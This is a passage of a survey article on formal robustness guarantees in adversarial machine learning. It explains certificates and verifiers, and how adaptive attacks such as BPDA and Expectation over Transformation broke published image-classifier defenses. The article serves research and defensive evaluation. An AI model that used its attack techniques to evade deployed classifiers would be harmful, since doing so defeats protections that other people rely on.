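# Formal guarantees in adversarial machine learning: which held up and which were broken

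## What a formal guarantee says and the ways it can fail

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and defenses against them. Much of it concerns classifiers, which are programs that assign an input, such as a photograph, an email or a piece of software, to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on an adversarial example, which is an input altered to make the classifier get it wrong. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that, under stated premises, no alteration of a stated kind will succeed.

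*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to two groups working independently. Battista Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker can evade a trained classifier by solving a minimization problem to find the right change to the input. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". Most of the defenses that followed had no proofs, and stronger attacks kept defeating them. From about 2017, researchers offered proofs, first for image classifiers and later for training data and for language models' refusals.

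### How a small change flips an answer

A typical classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. It receives an image as a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three in a color image), on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Editing the image means adding a second list of numbers to the first, value by value.

Suppose a toy classifier takes a grayscale image of 10,000 pixels, multiplies each pixel by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. It labels the image "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. One photograph of a cat scores +0.5. An attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.007 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.00007, but all 10,000 together lower it by 0.7, to −0.2, and the label becomes "dog". Random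 noise of the same size would typically shift the total by only about 0.007, a hundredth as much, because most of the changes would cancel out.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples exist mainly because small changes to many inputs add up. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, changing each input by ε can move the weighted sum by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even if the change to each pixel stays the same size. In a test on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, changing each pixel by up to 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In the paper's best-known example, the image classifier GoogLeNet labeled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, after a change no larger than the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

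The toy attacker read the direction of each change straight off the weights. A deep network has no single list of weights to read, so attackers compute a gradient: for each pixel, the rate at which the model's loss (the error measure that training tries to reduce) rises as that pixel gets brighter. An attack that follows this slope is a gradient-based attack. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step,

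x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss),

so that every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction hurts. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back whenever it strays past the limit. It is usually much the stronger of the two, according to Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, but on a deep network neither method is certain to find the worst change available.

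### What the attacker may do

Any claim of robustness needs a limit on the attacker, since someone who can replace the whole image can change the answer. The usual limit is on a norm, a measure of the size of a change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three in common use. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels that differ. Whether an attack counts as small depends on the norm. The attack on the toy classifier measures 0.007 in ℓ∞, 0.7 in ℓ2 and 10,000 in ℓ0. Another attack on the same photograph could change 51 well-chosen pixels from one end of the scale to the other, which measures only 51 in ℓ0 but 1 in ℓ∞, the largest value possible.

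The perturbation set consists of all the altered inputs the attacker may choose from. It is often a ball containing every image within a distance ε of the original. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no norm matches human perception perfectly, and the mismatch matters a good deal.

The perturbation set is one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defense itself, because without one a claim of security is either impossible to refute or trivially false. Some attackers want any wrong answer, some want a particular one, and a malware author only wants a malicious file to be classified as benign. A white-box attacker knows the model's full design and parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs.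 Black-box attackers can still be effective, since an attack built on an imitation of the model often works on the original too. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend Kerckhoffs' principle, which cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century and which assumes that the attacker knows how the defense works. The defender may still keep a small, replaceable secret, such as random noise drawn afresh for each input.

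### The claim itself

Write f for the classifier, x for the input and ε for the attacker's limit. The robustness claim is then:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

In words, every input in the ball gets the same answer as the input at its center. A certificate is a proof of this for one x, and the certified radius is the size of the ball that the proof covers. For the toy classifier, the proof takes two lines. If no pixel moves by more than ε, the total cannot move by more than 10,000 × 0.01 × ε, or 100ε. The photograph scores 0.5, so no change smaller than 0.005 per pixel can flip it. The proof does not depend on the attack method, so it also covers methods that nobody has invented yet.

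People often take the formula for three other claims that it does not contain.

The guarantee does not ensure that the classifier's answer is correct, because the formula compares f(x′) with f(x) and does not include the true class. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with a classifier that returns the same class for every input. No change to the input can alter its answer, so the formula holds at every input and for every ε. With ten equally common classes, this classifier is right 10% of the time.

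For that reason researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also carry a certificate at a given radius. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tested randomized smoothing, a certification method based on random noise, on ImageNet photographs. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, it certified 70.06% of the images but had a certified accuracy of 56.08%, so about one in five certified answers was wrong.

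A certificate also does not show that an input is free of tampering. If an attacker moves every pixel of the cat picture by 0.02, the score drops by 2, to −1.5, and the altered picture is classified as a "dog" with a certified radius of 0.015, three times that of the original. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) seem to contradict this in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, where they prove that an input that passes the certification check is not an adversarial example. Their proof assumes that the original lies within ε of the input received, so if every image within ε of that input gets the same answer, the original does too. The attacker who moved every pixel by 0.02 violated that assumption, and the recipient cannot check it without the original.

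The formula does not show that the system is secure. Cullen and colleagues list attacks that a certificate of this kind does not cover, including rotating the image, planting a hidden trigger during training and stealing the model. They worry that the word "guarantee" leads users to drop other precautions, and call the result security theater. Mangal and colleagues defend the research, arguing that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because both groups agree on what the theorem proves and meeting a minimum requirement is not enough to make a system secure.

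### Bounds from above and from below

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest change that flips the answer, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If an attack of size 0.007 succeeds and the certificate has radius 0.005, the smallest such change is between 0.005 and 0.007. In the toy case the certificate is exact. For deep networks the gap between the bounds can be wide, and the true value may lie anywhere in it.

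Over a whole test set, accuracy against the best available attacks, known as empirical robustness, is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a later attack may lower it. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, so no attack within the threat model can push accuracy below it. A failed attack proves neither robustness nor vulnerability, because the attack may have been weak or unlucky.

Carlini and colleagues note that the lower bound holds if the proof is correct and applies only to the certified inputs. Users, however, care about future inputs. To handle these, the system can run the check on each new input and decline to answer when the check fails. Alternatively, developers can use the test set as a sample to estimate how the model will do on similar data, but this assumes that future inputs will resemble the sample.

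A verifier, the program that issues certificates, is sound if it never certifies a false claim and complete if it certifies every true one. Neither property is enough by itself, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Exact verification, which has both properties, is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged), so the known exact methods can take exponential time in the worst case. Most practical verifiers give up completeness and instead check a larger, simpler set that contains every output the attacker could cause. If everything in that set is safe, the attacker can't cause an unsafe output. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) explains that when the set is too loose, it can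 include outputs in the wrong class even though the input is robust. The verifier then withholds the certificate, so a missing certificate is not evidence that an input is vulnerable.

### Five ways a guarantee can fail

"The defense was broken" can mean quite different things, and they call for different repairs.

The proof may be wrong. Suppose a network has two layers, each of which can triple the size of a change, so together they can multiply it by nine. If the proof adds the two factors instead of multiplying them, it gives a bound of six, and the certified radii are 50% too large.

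A guarantee can also fail when the proof is correct but the real system violates one of its assumptions. For example, a theorem might require fresh random noise that the attacker cannot predict, while the product generates its noise from a fixed seed published in its manual.

A guarantee can fail because the code does not compute what the proof describes. For example, a programmer might mean to measure the top class's lead over the runner-up but mistakenly measure its lead over the third-place class. The theorem would still hold, but the certificates would be false. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports soundness faults in both the design and the implementation of earlier certifiers.

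Sometimes the guarantee holds, but the attacker acts outside the threat model. For example, an attacker might tilt the camera by two degrees when the certificate covers only changes of up to 0.005 per pixel. Carlini and colleagues insist that such a result, however useful, "is not a break of the defense", because the defenders never claimed to stop it. The camera's owner may still consider it a failure of the defense.

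Finally, a guarantee can be true but too weak to matter. For example, a certificate against changes of up to 0.0001 per pixel is useless for images in 8-bit files. The smallest change such a file can hold is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the certificate covers only the original image. Real certificates cover more than this, but the ImageNet radius of 0.14 is still small. An ImageNet classifier typically takes in about 150,000 numbers per image. Changing each of them by one brightness step, as in the panda attack, makes an ℓ2 change of roughly 1.5, about eleven times the certified radius.

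The location of a counterexample helps to distinguish these cases. If an altered input inside the certified ball gets a different answer, the proof, a premise or the code is wrong, and the claim needs correcting. Certificates from randomized methods can also fail by chance, since they carry a small stated probability of error. If every counterexample lies outside the ball, they don't contradict the theorem, and the remaining question is whether the ball was the right shape and large enough for the attacks the system will face.

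## Defenses without proofs and what adaptive attacks did to them

Designers of defenses without proofs report empirical robustness, which holds only until someone finds a stronger attack. That attack is often an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a small one, by training the small network on the large one's class probabilities instead of plain labels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defense. They kept both networks the same size and changed the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns its scores z into probabilities:

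softmax(z/T)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The number T is called the temperature. They trained both networks at a high temperature, up to 100, and set it back to 1 after training. Their attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes).

Defensive distillation left attackers without a usable gradient but did not remove the adversarial examples. A network trained at temperature T = 100 learns to produce scores about 100 times larger to offset the division by T, and the scores stay large when T returns to 1. The softmax then gives one class a probability so close to 1 that the gradient, stored as a 32-bit number, rounds to zero. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T before the softmax, made two other small changes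 to the attack, and got the network to give the wrong answer they had chosen on 96.4% of the digits. A month later they published new attacks that succeeded on every image in all three norms, and found that raising the temperature did not move adversarial examples any further from the original images. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that attackers could now evade the method and proposed a variant.

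### Nine defenses from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that argued for robustness against white-box attackers without offering a proof. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design left an attacker without a useful gradient. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, under the threat model each paper had specified.

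The study excluded two accepted papers with provable claims and one that claimed only black-box security. Because it didn't attack any defense with a proof, it provides no evidence about how well proofs hold up.

Gradients became useless in three ways.

*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, usually because some step of the defense is not smooth. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of bits, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Changing the pixel to 0.67 changes no bit, so the computed slope is zero. Athalye and colleagues got around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the real defense to get its output but computes the slope as if a similar, smooth function stood in its place. Each step is slightly off, but the attack still succeeds over many steps. Thermometer encoding's designers had reported 50% accuracy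 on CIFAR-10 with the encoding alone, and BPDA reduced this to 0%.

*Stochastic gradients* come from defenses that make random choices each time they run, so a gradient computed for one set of choices may be useless for the next. One of the nine resized each image to a random size and padded it at a random position. Its designers had dismissed an attack over a larger range of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many sets of random choices, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT), and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%.

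*Vanishing or exploding gradients* appear when the input goes through a long loop of computation before it reaches the classifier. The gradient is then a product of many factors, so it shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large. PixelDefend, which replaces a suspicious image with a more probable one nearby, had a reported accuracy of 46%. Accuracy fell to 9% when attackers used BPDA to avoid differentiating through the loop. Defense-GAN, a similar defense tested on MNIST, was the one defense that was only partially broken, with the attack succeeding 45% of the time.

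To an evaluator, all of these look just like robustness: the attack runs, finds nothing, and accuracy stays high. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that should arouse suspicion:

- a one-step attack does better than a many-step attack;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one;
- an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images;
- random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
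- a larger ε does not help the attacker.

They warned that the list might not catch every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a test that could clear a defense. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) presented a defense that adds learned amounts of random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. On 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, the noise seemed to raise accuracy under a ten-step attack from 65.44% to 70.26%. When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy was 62.70%, lower than with no noise.

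### Better evaluations, same result

Almost nobody tested defenses against adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly everyone did by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They selected thirteen recent defenses from the three main machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them. Because they chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas, the result doesn't estimate the field's failure rate, but it shows that the adaptive attacks designers run on their own defenses can be far too weak.

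One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately destroys gradients. Each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes in the input make the output jump. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for their strongest version. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the slope over 20,000 random points around each image, and accuracy dropped to 0.16%.

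Another defense, The Odds are Odd, tries to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to the input and measuring how the class scores change. It can detect attacks that stop just past the boundary between two classes, because noise easily flips the answer back, and attacks that push as far as they can, because the model's confidence becomes abnormally high. The reported detection rate was 71.4%. The designers had tried an attack that averaged over the noise, but it aimed only for a wrong answer and so produced images that the model classified with too much confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image of another class and altered the input until its scores matched that image's scores. The detector caught 17% of these in its simpler setting, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

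The attacks that broke these defenses needed no new techniques. The designers had mostly tested their defenses with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without asking what would break their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defenses.

The problem persisted in 2024. In a talk that year, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini ran the published code of a defense from the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top security conference. The classifier scored 92% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 100% under the designers' own attack, although an attack should not make a classifier better. Carlini changed one character to reverse the direction of the attack's steps, and accuracy fell to about 5%.

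*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes how the same trick reduced the accuracy of SABRE, a defense from the same conference, to 4%. This was the fourth version of SABRE's code, and a one-line change had broken each of the earlier three. Reviewers had accepted the original paper even though it reported roughly 93% accuracy at ε = 0.5, which is impossible because a change of 0.5 per pixel can turn any picture solid gray.

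### Adversarial training

The two ICLR 2018 defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. The standard version comes from Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

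min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Here y is the correct class and δ is the attacker's change. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss, and the defender chooses the model's weights to minimize that maximum. In practice, the training program alters each batch of images with projected gradient descent, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, and repeats.

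An exact solution to the inner problem would show how safe each training image was. Projected gradient descent can miss the worst δ, however, so a low training loss does not guarantee robustness to other attacks or on new images. The quality of the attack used in training matters greatly. Thermometer encoding, combined with adversarial training against a weak attack, had a reported accuracy of 80%. BPDA cut that to 30%, below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

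Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy that Madry and colleagues had claimed, and recorded 47% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. Most later work uses 8/255, which lets each color value move by eight brightness steps. Since 2020 the usual yardstick has been AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs it on submitted models and lowers a model's score if anyone finds a stronger attack. These are some of the leading adversarially trained models on its CIFAR-10 list at 8/255:

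| Year | What the designers used | Accuracy without attack | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Madry and colleagues' original method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabeled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra data and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a still larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

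The last row comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024), and its figure was still the best in April 2026. Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points from 2018 to 2020 and by about 8 since then. Under attack, even the best model misclassifies about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. In the 2024 talk, Carlini called this a plateau after more than 9,000 papers and said he expected defenses for language models to be even harder to evaluate.

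One entry on the list, MeanSparse, has a higher AutoAttack score. It adds an operation to an already trained network, and it raised the score of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack using BPDA then lowered the score to 73.10%, below what the network had scored without the addition. The same thing happened on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, where MeanSparse fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, while a later attack on the underlying network lowered its score only from 42.67% to 42.66%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives 75.28%, the figure from before the correction, as the top CIFAR-10 result.

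Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel reports 99.5% accuracy for the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, so the 2024 network makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on these images. Some of that gap comes from differences in network design. Across the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, robust models trail the best ordinary classifier by an average of 12 points, but trail ordinary networks of the same or similar design by 7.6.

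### What its survival says about proofs

Adversarial training shows that a defense can be robust without a proof. Madry and colleagues' method has faced years of attacks from people who knew exactly how it worked, and its accuracy under attack has fallen only from 47% to 44.04%. This evidence is convincing partly because adversarial training leaves an ordinary network with usable gradients. If a good attack fails on such a network, the most likely explanation is that there is no adversarial example to find, whereas on a network with added rounding, noise and loops, the first explanation to consider is that these additions blocked the attack. RobustBench therefore restricts defenses that mainly interfere with gradient attacks, but makes an exception for those with provable guarantees.

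In 2018, nobody could have told from the reported numbers which defenses would survive. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack, far higher than adversarial training alone, but outside attackers found that it was the weaker defense. A sound proof would have given a lower bound on the true accuracy when the defense was published.

In 2020, getting a proven lower bound on robust accuracy meant giving up a lot of accuracy. RobustBench lists a small network from that year, trained so that a verifier could certify it, with a certified accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy on the test images lies between those two figures. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The best adversarially trained network of the same year had an accuracy of 91.10% on unaltered images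 and 65.87% under attack, about twice the certified network's figure in each case, but it had no proven lower bound.

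## Deterministic certificates for neural networks

A ball around an image contains too many inputs to test one at a time, so a verifier has to cover all of them with a single calculation. Verifiers for neural networks do this in three main ways. Exact methods search through every way the network can behave inside the ball. Bound propagation computes a range that must contain the output, and Lipschitz methods use a limit on how fast the output can change. None of these methods uses random sampling, so their certificates have no probability of error.

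### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.3.

The input belongs to class A if y is positive and to class B otherwise. At x = (1, 0) both units output 1, so y = 0.3 and the answer is A. The attacker may change each input by up to ε = 0.1.

Inside this ball, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both stay between 0.8 and 1.2. Both units therefore pass their inputs through unchanged, and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) + 0.3 = 2x₂ + 0.3. x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the true range of y is [0.1, 0.5] and the input is robust.

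Interval arithmetic, the form of bound propagation that needs the least computation, handles each unit separately. It gives a range of [0.8, 1.2] for both h₁ and h₂, so the lower bound on y is 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.1 and the upper bound is 0.7. The lower bound is negative, so there is no certificate. But no attack can reach −0.1, because h₁ = 0.8 requires x₁ = 0.9 and h₂ = 1.2 requires x₁ = 1.1.

With ε = 0.05, each unit lies in [0.9, 1.1] and the intervals give [0.1, 0.5], which certifies the input. The intervals certify this input for any ε below 0.075, but it is robust up to 0.15.

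### Exact verification

A ReLU unit is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, returning zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a linear program can find its lowest output. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids trying every combination of active and inactive units. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, by treating each unit's input and output as separate variables. These may violate the ReLU rule at first, and Reluplex repairs the violations one by one. It splits a unit into an active and an inactive case only when the repairs keep failing.

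Mixed-integer programming hands the same problem to a general-purpose solver. For a unit whose input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the programmer adds a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. The solver then looks for the lowest y that satisfies all the constraints.

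Branch and bound begins with a lower bound on y that is quick to compute. If the bound is positive, the proof is finished. If not, the verifier splits one undecided unit into its two cases and bounds each again, until every branch has a positive bound or one yields a real counterexample. Tighter bounds mean fewer splits, so exact verification now relies heavily on the inexact methods.

### Bound propagation

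Interval bound propagation (IBP) describes the possible values at each layer as a box with center c and radius r. A layer with weights W and offset b moves the center to Wc + b and changes the radius to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. IBP then applies ReLU to both ends of each interval. This takes little more computation than running the network twice, but the bounds get looser from layer to layer.

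Linear relaxations are tighter because they keep track of how each unit depends on the input. When a unit's input z can fall on either side of zero, its output lies between two straight lines:

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The mixed-integer constraints also reduce to the upper line if the switch a may take fractional values. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter used this relaxation in 2018 to train networks with certificates. CROWN, a method from the same year, carries the two lines back through the network to get a linear bound in terms of the original input.

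The difference appears in the hand-worked network at x = (0.1, 0), with ε still 0.1. Both units now have inputs between −0.1 and 0.3, so each could be active or inactive. Interval bounds put each unit's output in [0, 0.3] and y at 0 or above, which falls just short of proving that y is positive.

For the linear bound, the upper line gives h₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.075. CROWN sets α by a simple rule, which here gives α = 1 and so h₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂. Putting the two together,

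y ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 0.225 ≥ 0.05,

and the input is certified. With α = 0.75 the x₁ terms cancel, leaving y ≥ 1.5x₂ + 0.225 ≥ 0.075. A single split then closes the gap. If x₁ − x₂ is positive, h₂ equals it exactly and y ≥ 2x₂ + 0.3 ≥ 0.1. If it is not, h₂ is zero and y ≥ 0.3. The true minimum is 0.1.

The verifier α,β-CROWN automates these steps. It tunes every α by gradient ascent, uses further variables called β to include the splits in the bounds, and runs many branches in parallel on a graphics processor. For smaller networks it can also call a mixed-integer solver. It won the 2026 round of the field's annual contest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. In the regular track α,β-CROWN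 proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others, with one wrong or unsupported answer. Vibecheck, which its developers produced by getting an AI model to write the program ("vibe coding"), came a close second with 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0.

Even the contest winner, α,β-CROWN, runs out of time on fairly small networks. One set of problems in the contest came from six image classifiers that their designer had trained to be easy to certify. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 cases undecided. The undecided share was highest, at 14.33% of test images, for a wide network with a certified accuracy of 60.28%, so that network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. A narrower network trained for the same radius has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, so these figures don't show which of the two is more robust.

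### Lipschitz bounds

A function F has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖.

The margin is the top class's lead over the runner-up. An attacker has to erase it to change the answer, and in the ℓ2 norm the margin can shrink by at most √2·L per unit of distance. The certified radius is therefore

margin / (√2 · L).

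If L is known in advance, the certificate costs one run of the network.

A network with a single score has certified radius |y|/L. In the network above, the first layer multiplies lengths by √2, ReLU never increases them, and the last layer multiplies them by at most √2, so L is at most 2. At x = (1, 0), the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.3/2 = 0.15. This radius happens to be exact, because y = 2x₂ + 0.3 reaches zero at x₂ = −0.15.

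The product of the layers' constants is exact here because the first layer stretches every direction equally. Most trained layers stretch some directions much more than others. Multiplying their constants assumes that every layer stretches the same change to the input as much as it can, which usually can't happen, so the product is too large and the resulting certificates are tiny. Designers therefore build networks out of orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths, so that each layer has a constant of 1.

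Networks certified with a Lipschitz bound L must also be trained for a large margin. GloRo networks, introduced in 2021, do this with an extra class that means "not certified". Its score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε, so the top class can beat it only if the margin is large enough for a certificate at radius ε. Training otherwise proceeds as usual. The guarantee fails if the computed L is smaller than the network's true Lipschitz constant, and the original GloRo code sometimes computed a value that was too small.

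A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 reduces it to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of 0.24.

Standard attention, the core operation of transformers and therefore of most language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant. It multiplies functions of the input by each other, so its sensitivity can grow without limit as the inputs grow. Researchers have built modified versions with a finite constant, but according to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

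### The two provable defenses of 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested the defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 but left out two papers with provable claims. The guarantees in those two papers were quite different.

In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) bounded the error that any attack could cause on a given test image, for networks with one hidden layer. They computed the bound with a semidefinite program, an optimization problem over matrices that standard solvers can handle. Because the bound was differentiable, they could train the network and its certificate together. On MNIST, they proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the test error above 35%.

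That guarantee was narrow, and better ones soon replaced it. Later in 2018 the same three researchers published *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. Their new method applies to any ReLU network and gave meaningful certificates for three networks that had not been trained for it. In 2026 the best certified error on MNIST at the same radius is about 1.5%.

Sinha and colleagues gave a statistical guarantee in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017). Their attacker may shift the whole data distribution as long as the average size of the shift is at most ρ, with no separate limit for each image. Anderson and colleagues give the general form of this problem, in which the defender minimizes the expected loss under the worst distribution in a ball around the data.

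The core of the guarantee takes one line. Let the attacker move each example z₀ to some z at a cost of ‖z − z₀‖², and choose any positive number γ. Then

average loss(z) ≤ average of [ max over z of ( loss(z) − γ‖z − z₀‖² ) ] + γρ,

because subtracting γ times the cost and adding it back changes nothing, and the average cost is at most ρ. To turn this into a usable certificate, the defender has to find the maximum inside the brackets. For a smooth loss and a large enough γ, that problem has a single peak, which gradient ascent can reliably find. A further term covers the difference between the training sample and the population it came from.

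The theorem limits the average loss over a population but does not certify the answer for any individual image. With ρ = 0.01, an attacker could move every image by 0.1, or move one image in a hundred by 1.0 and leave the rest unchanged. The conditions on smoothness and γ also favor small shifts, hence the word "some" in the title.

Nobody appears to have refuted either theorem. Like Raghunathan and colleagues, later researchers in certified training sought a proof for each input, and they improved on the earlier numbers by finding bounds that worked for larger networks.

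### Why training for a certificate costs accuracy

Adversarially trained networks are generally hard to certify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The network had 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, but α,β-CROWN did not verify any of the first ten test images when given 1,000 seconds for each.

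The usual remedy is to change the network until the verifier's bounds become tight. Certified training does this by minimizing an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training minimizes a lower bound. With IBP, training computes the box of possible outputs for each image, takes the corner that is worst for the correct class, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss there.

Intervals failed on the hand-worked network because both units contained x₁, which the last layer then subtracted away. A single unit computing 2x₂ + 0.3 would have the same output near that input, and its interval would be exact. IBP training pushes a network toward arrangements like this single unit. Large networks ordinarily rely heavily on adding and subtracting overlapping signals, so a network that must avoid this has less freedom to fit the data with the same number of units. Mao, Balauca and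 Vechev (2024) found in *CTBENCH* that networks with certified training have fewer active units, which is at least consistent with this explanation.

Training with tighter linear relaxations has consistently given worse results than training with intervals, even though tighter bounds should help because they overestimate the network's worst-case error less. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier work: tighter relaxations make the training objective less smooth and so harder to optimize, and interval training does more to make the finished network's bounds tight.

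CROWN-IBP is an early compromise between the two. It uses cheap intervals for the intermediate layers and a CROWN bound only for the final output, and can shift to pure intervals as training goes on. Newer methods mix certified training with adversarial training. MTL-IBP, for example, minimizes

w · (loss on the worst corner of the IBP box) + (1 − w) · (loss on an adversarial example),

and SABR computes the box for only a small region around an adversarial example. Neither of these is a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, but that does no harm to the guarantee. A sound verifier checks the finished network, and its proofs hold however the network came by its weights.

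Melis and colleagues used their adversarially trained network as a teacher for a certified one with the same architecture, which makes the accuracy lost to certification easier to isolate. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the certified network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.69%, about five points below the teacher's, and it classified 35.84% of the test images correctly with a proof. The loss was larger on unaltered images, where its accuracy was 53.69% and the teacher's was 73.55%. On MNIST, the certified network stayed within one point of its teacher on both measures.

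### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table gives accuracy on unaltered images first and certified accuracy second. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

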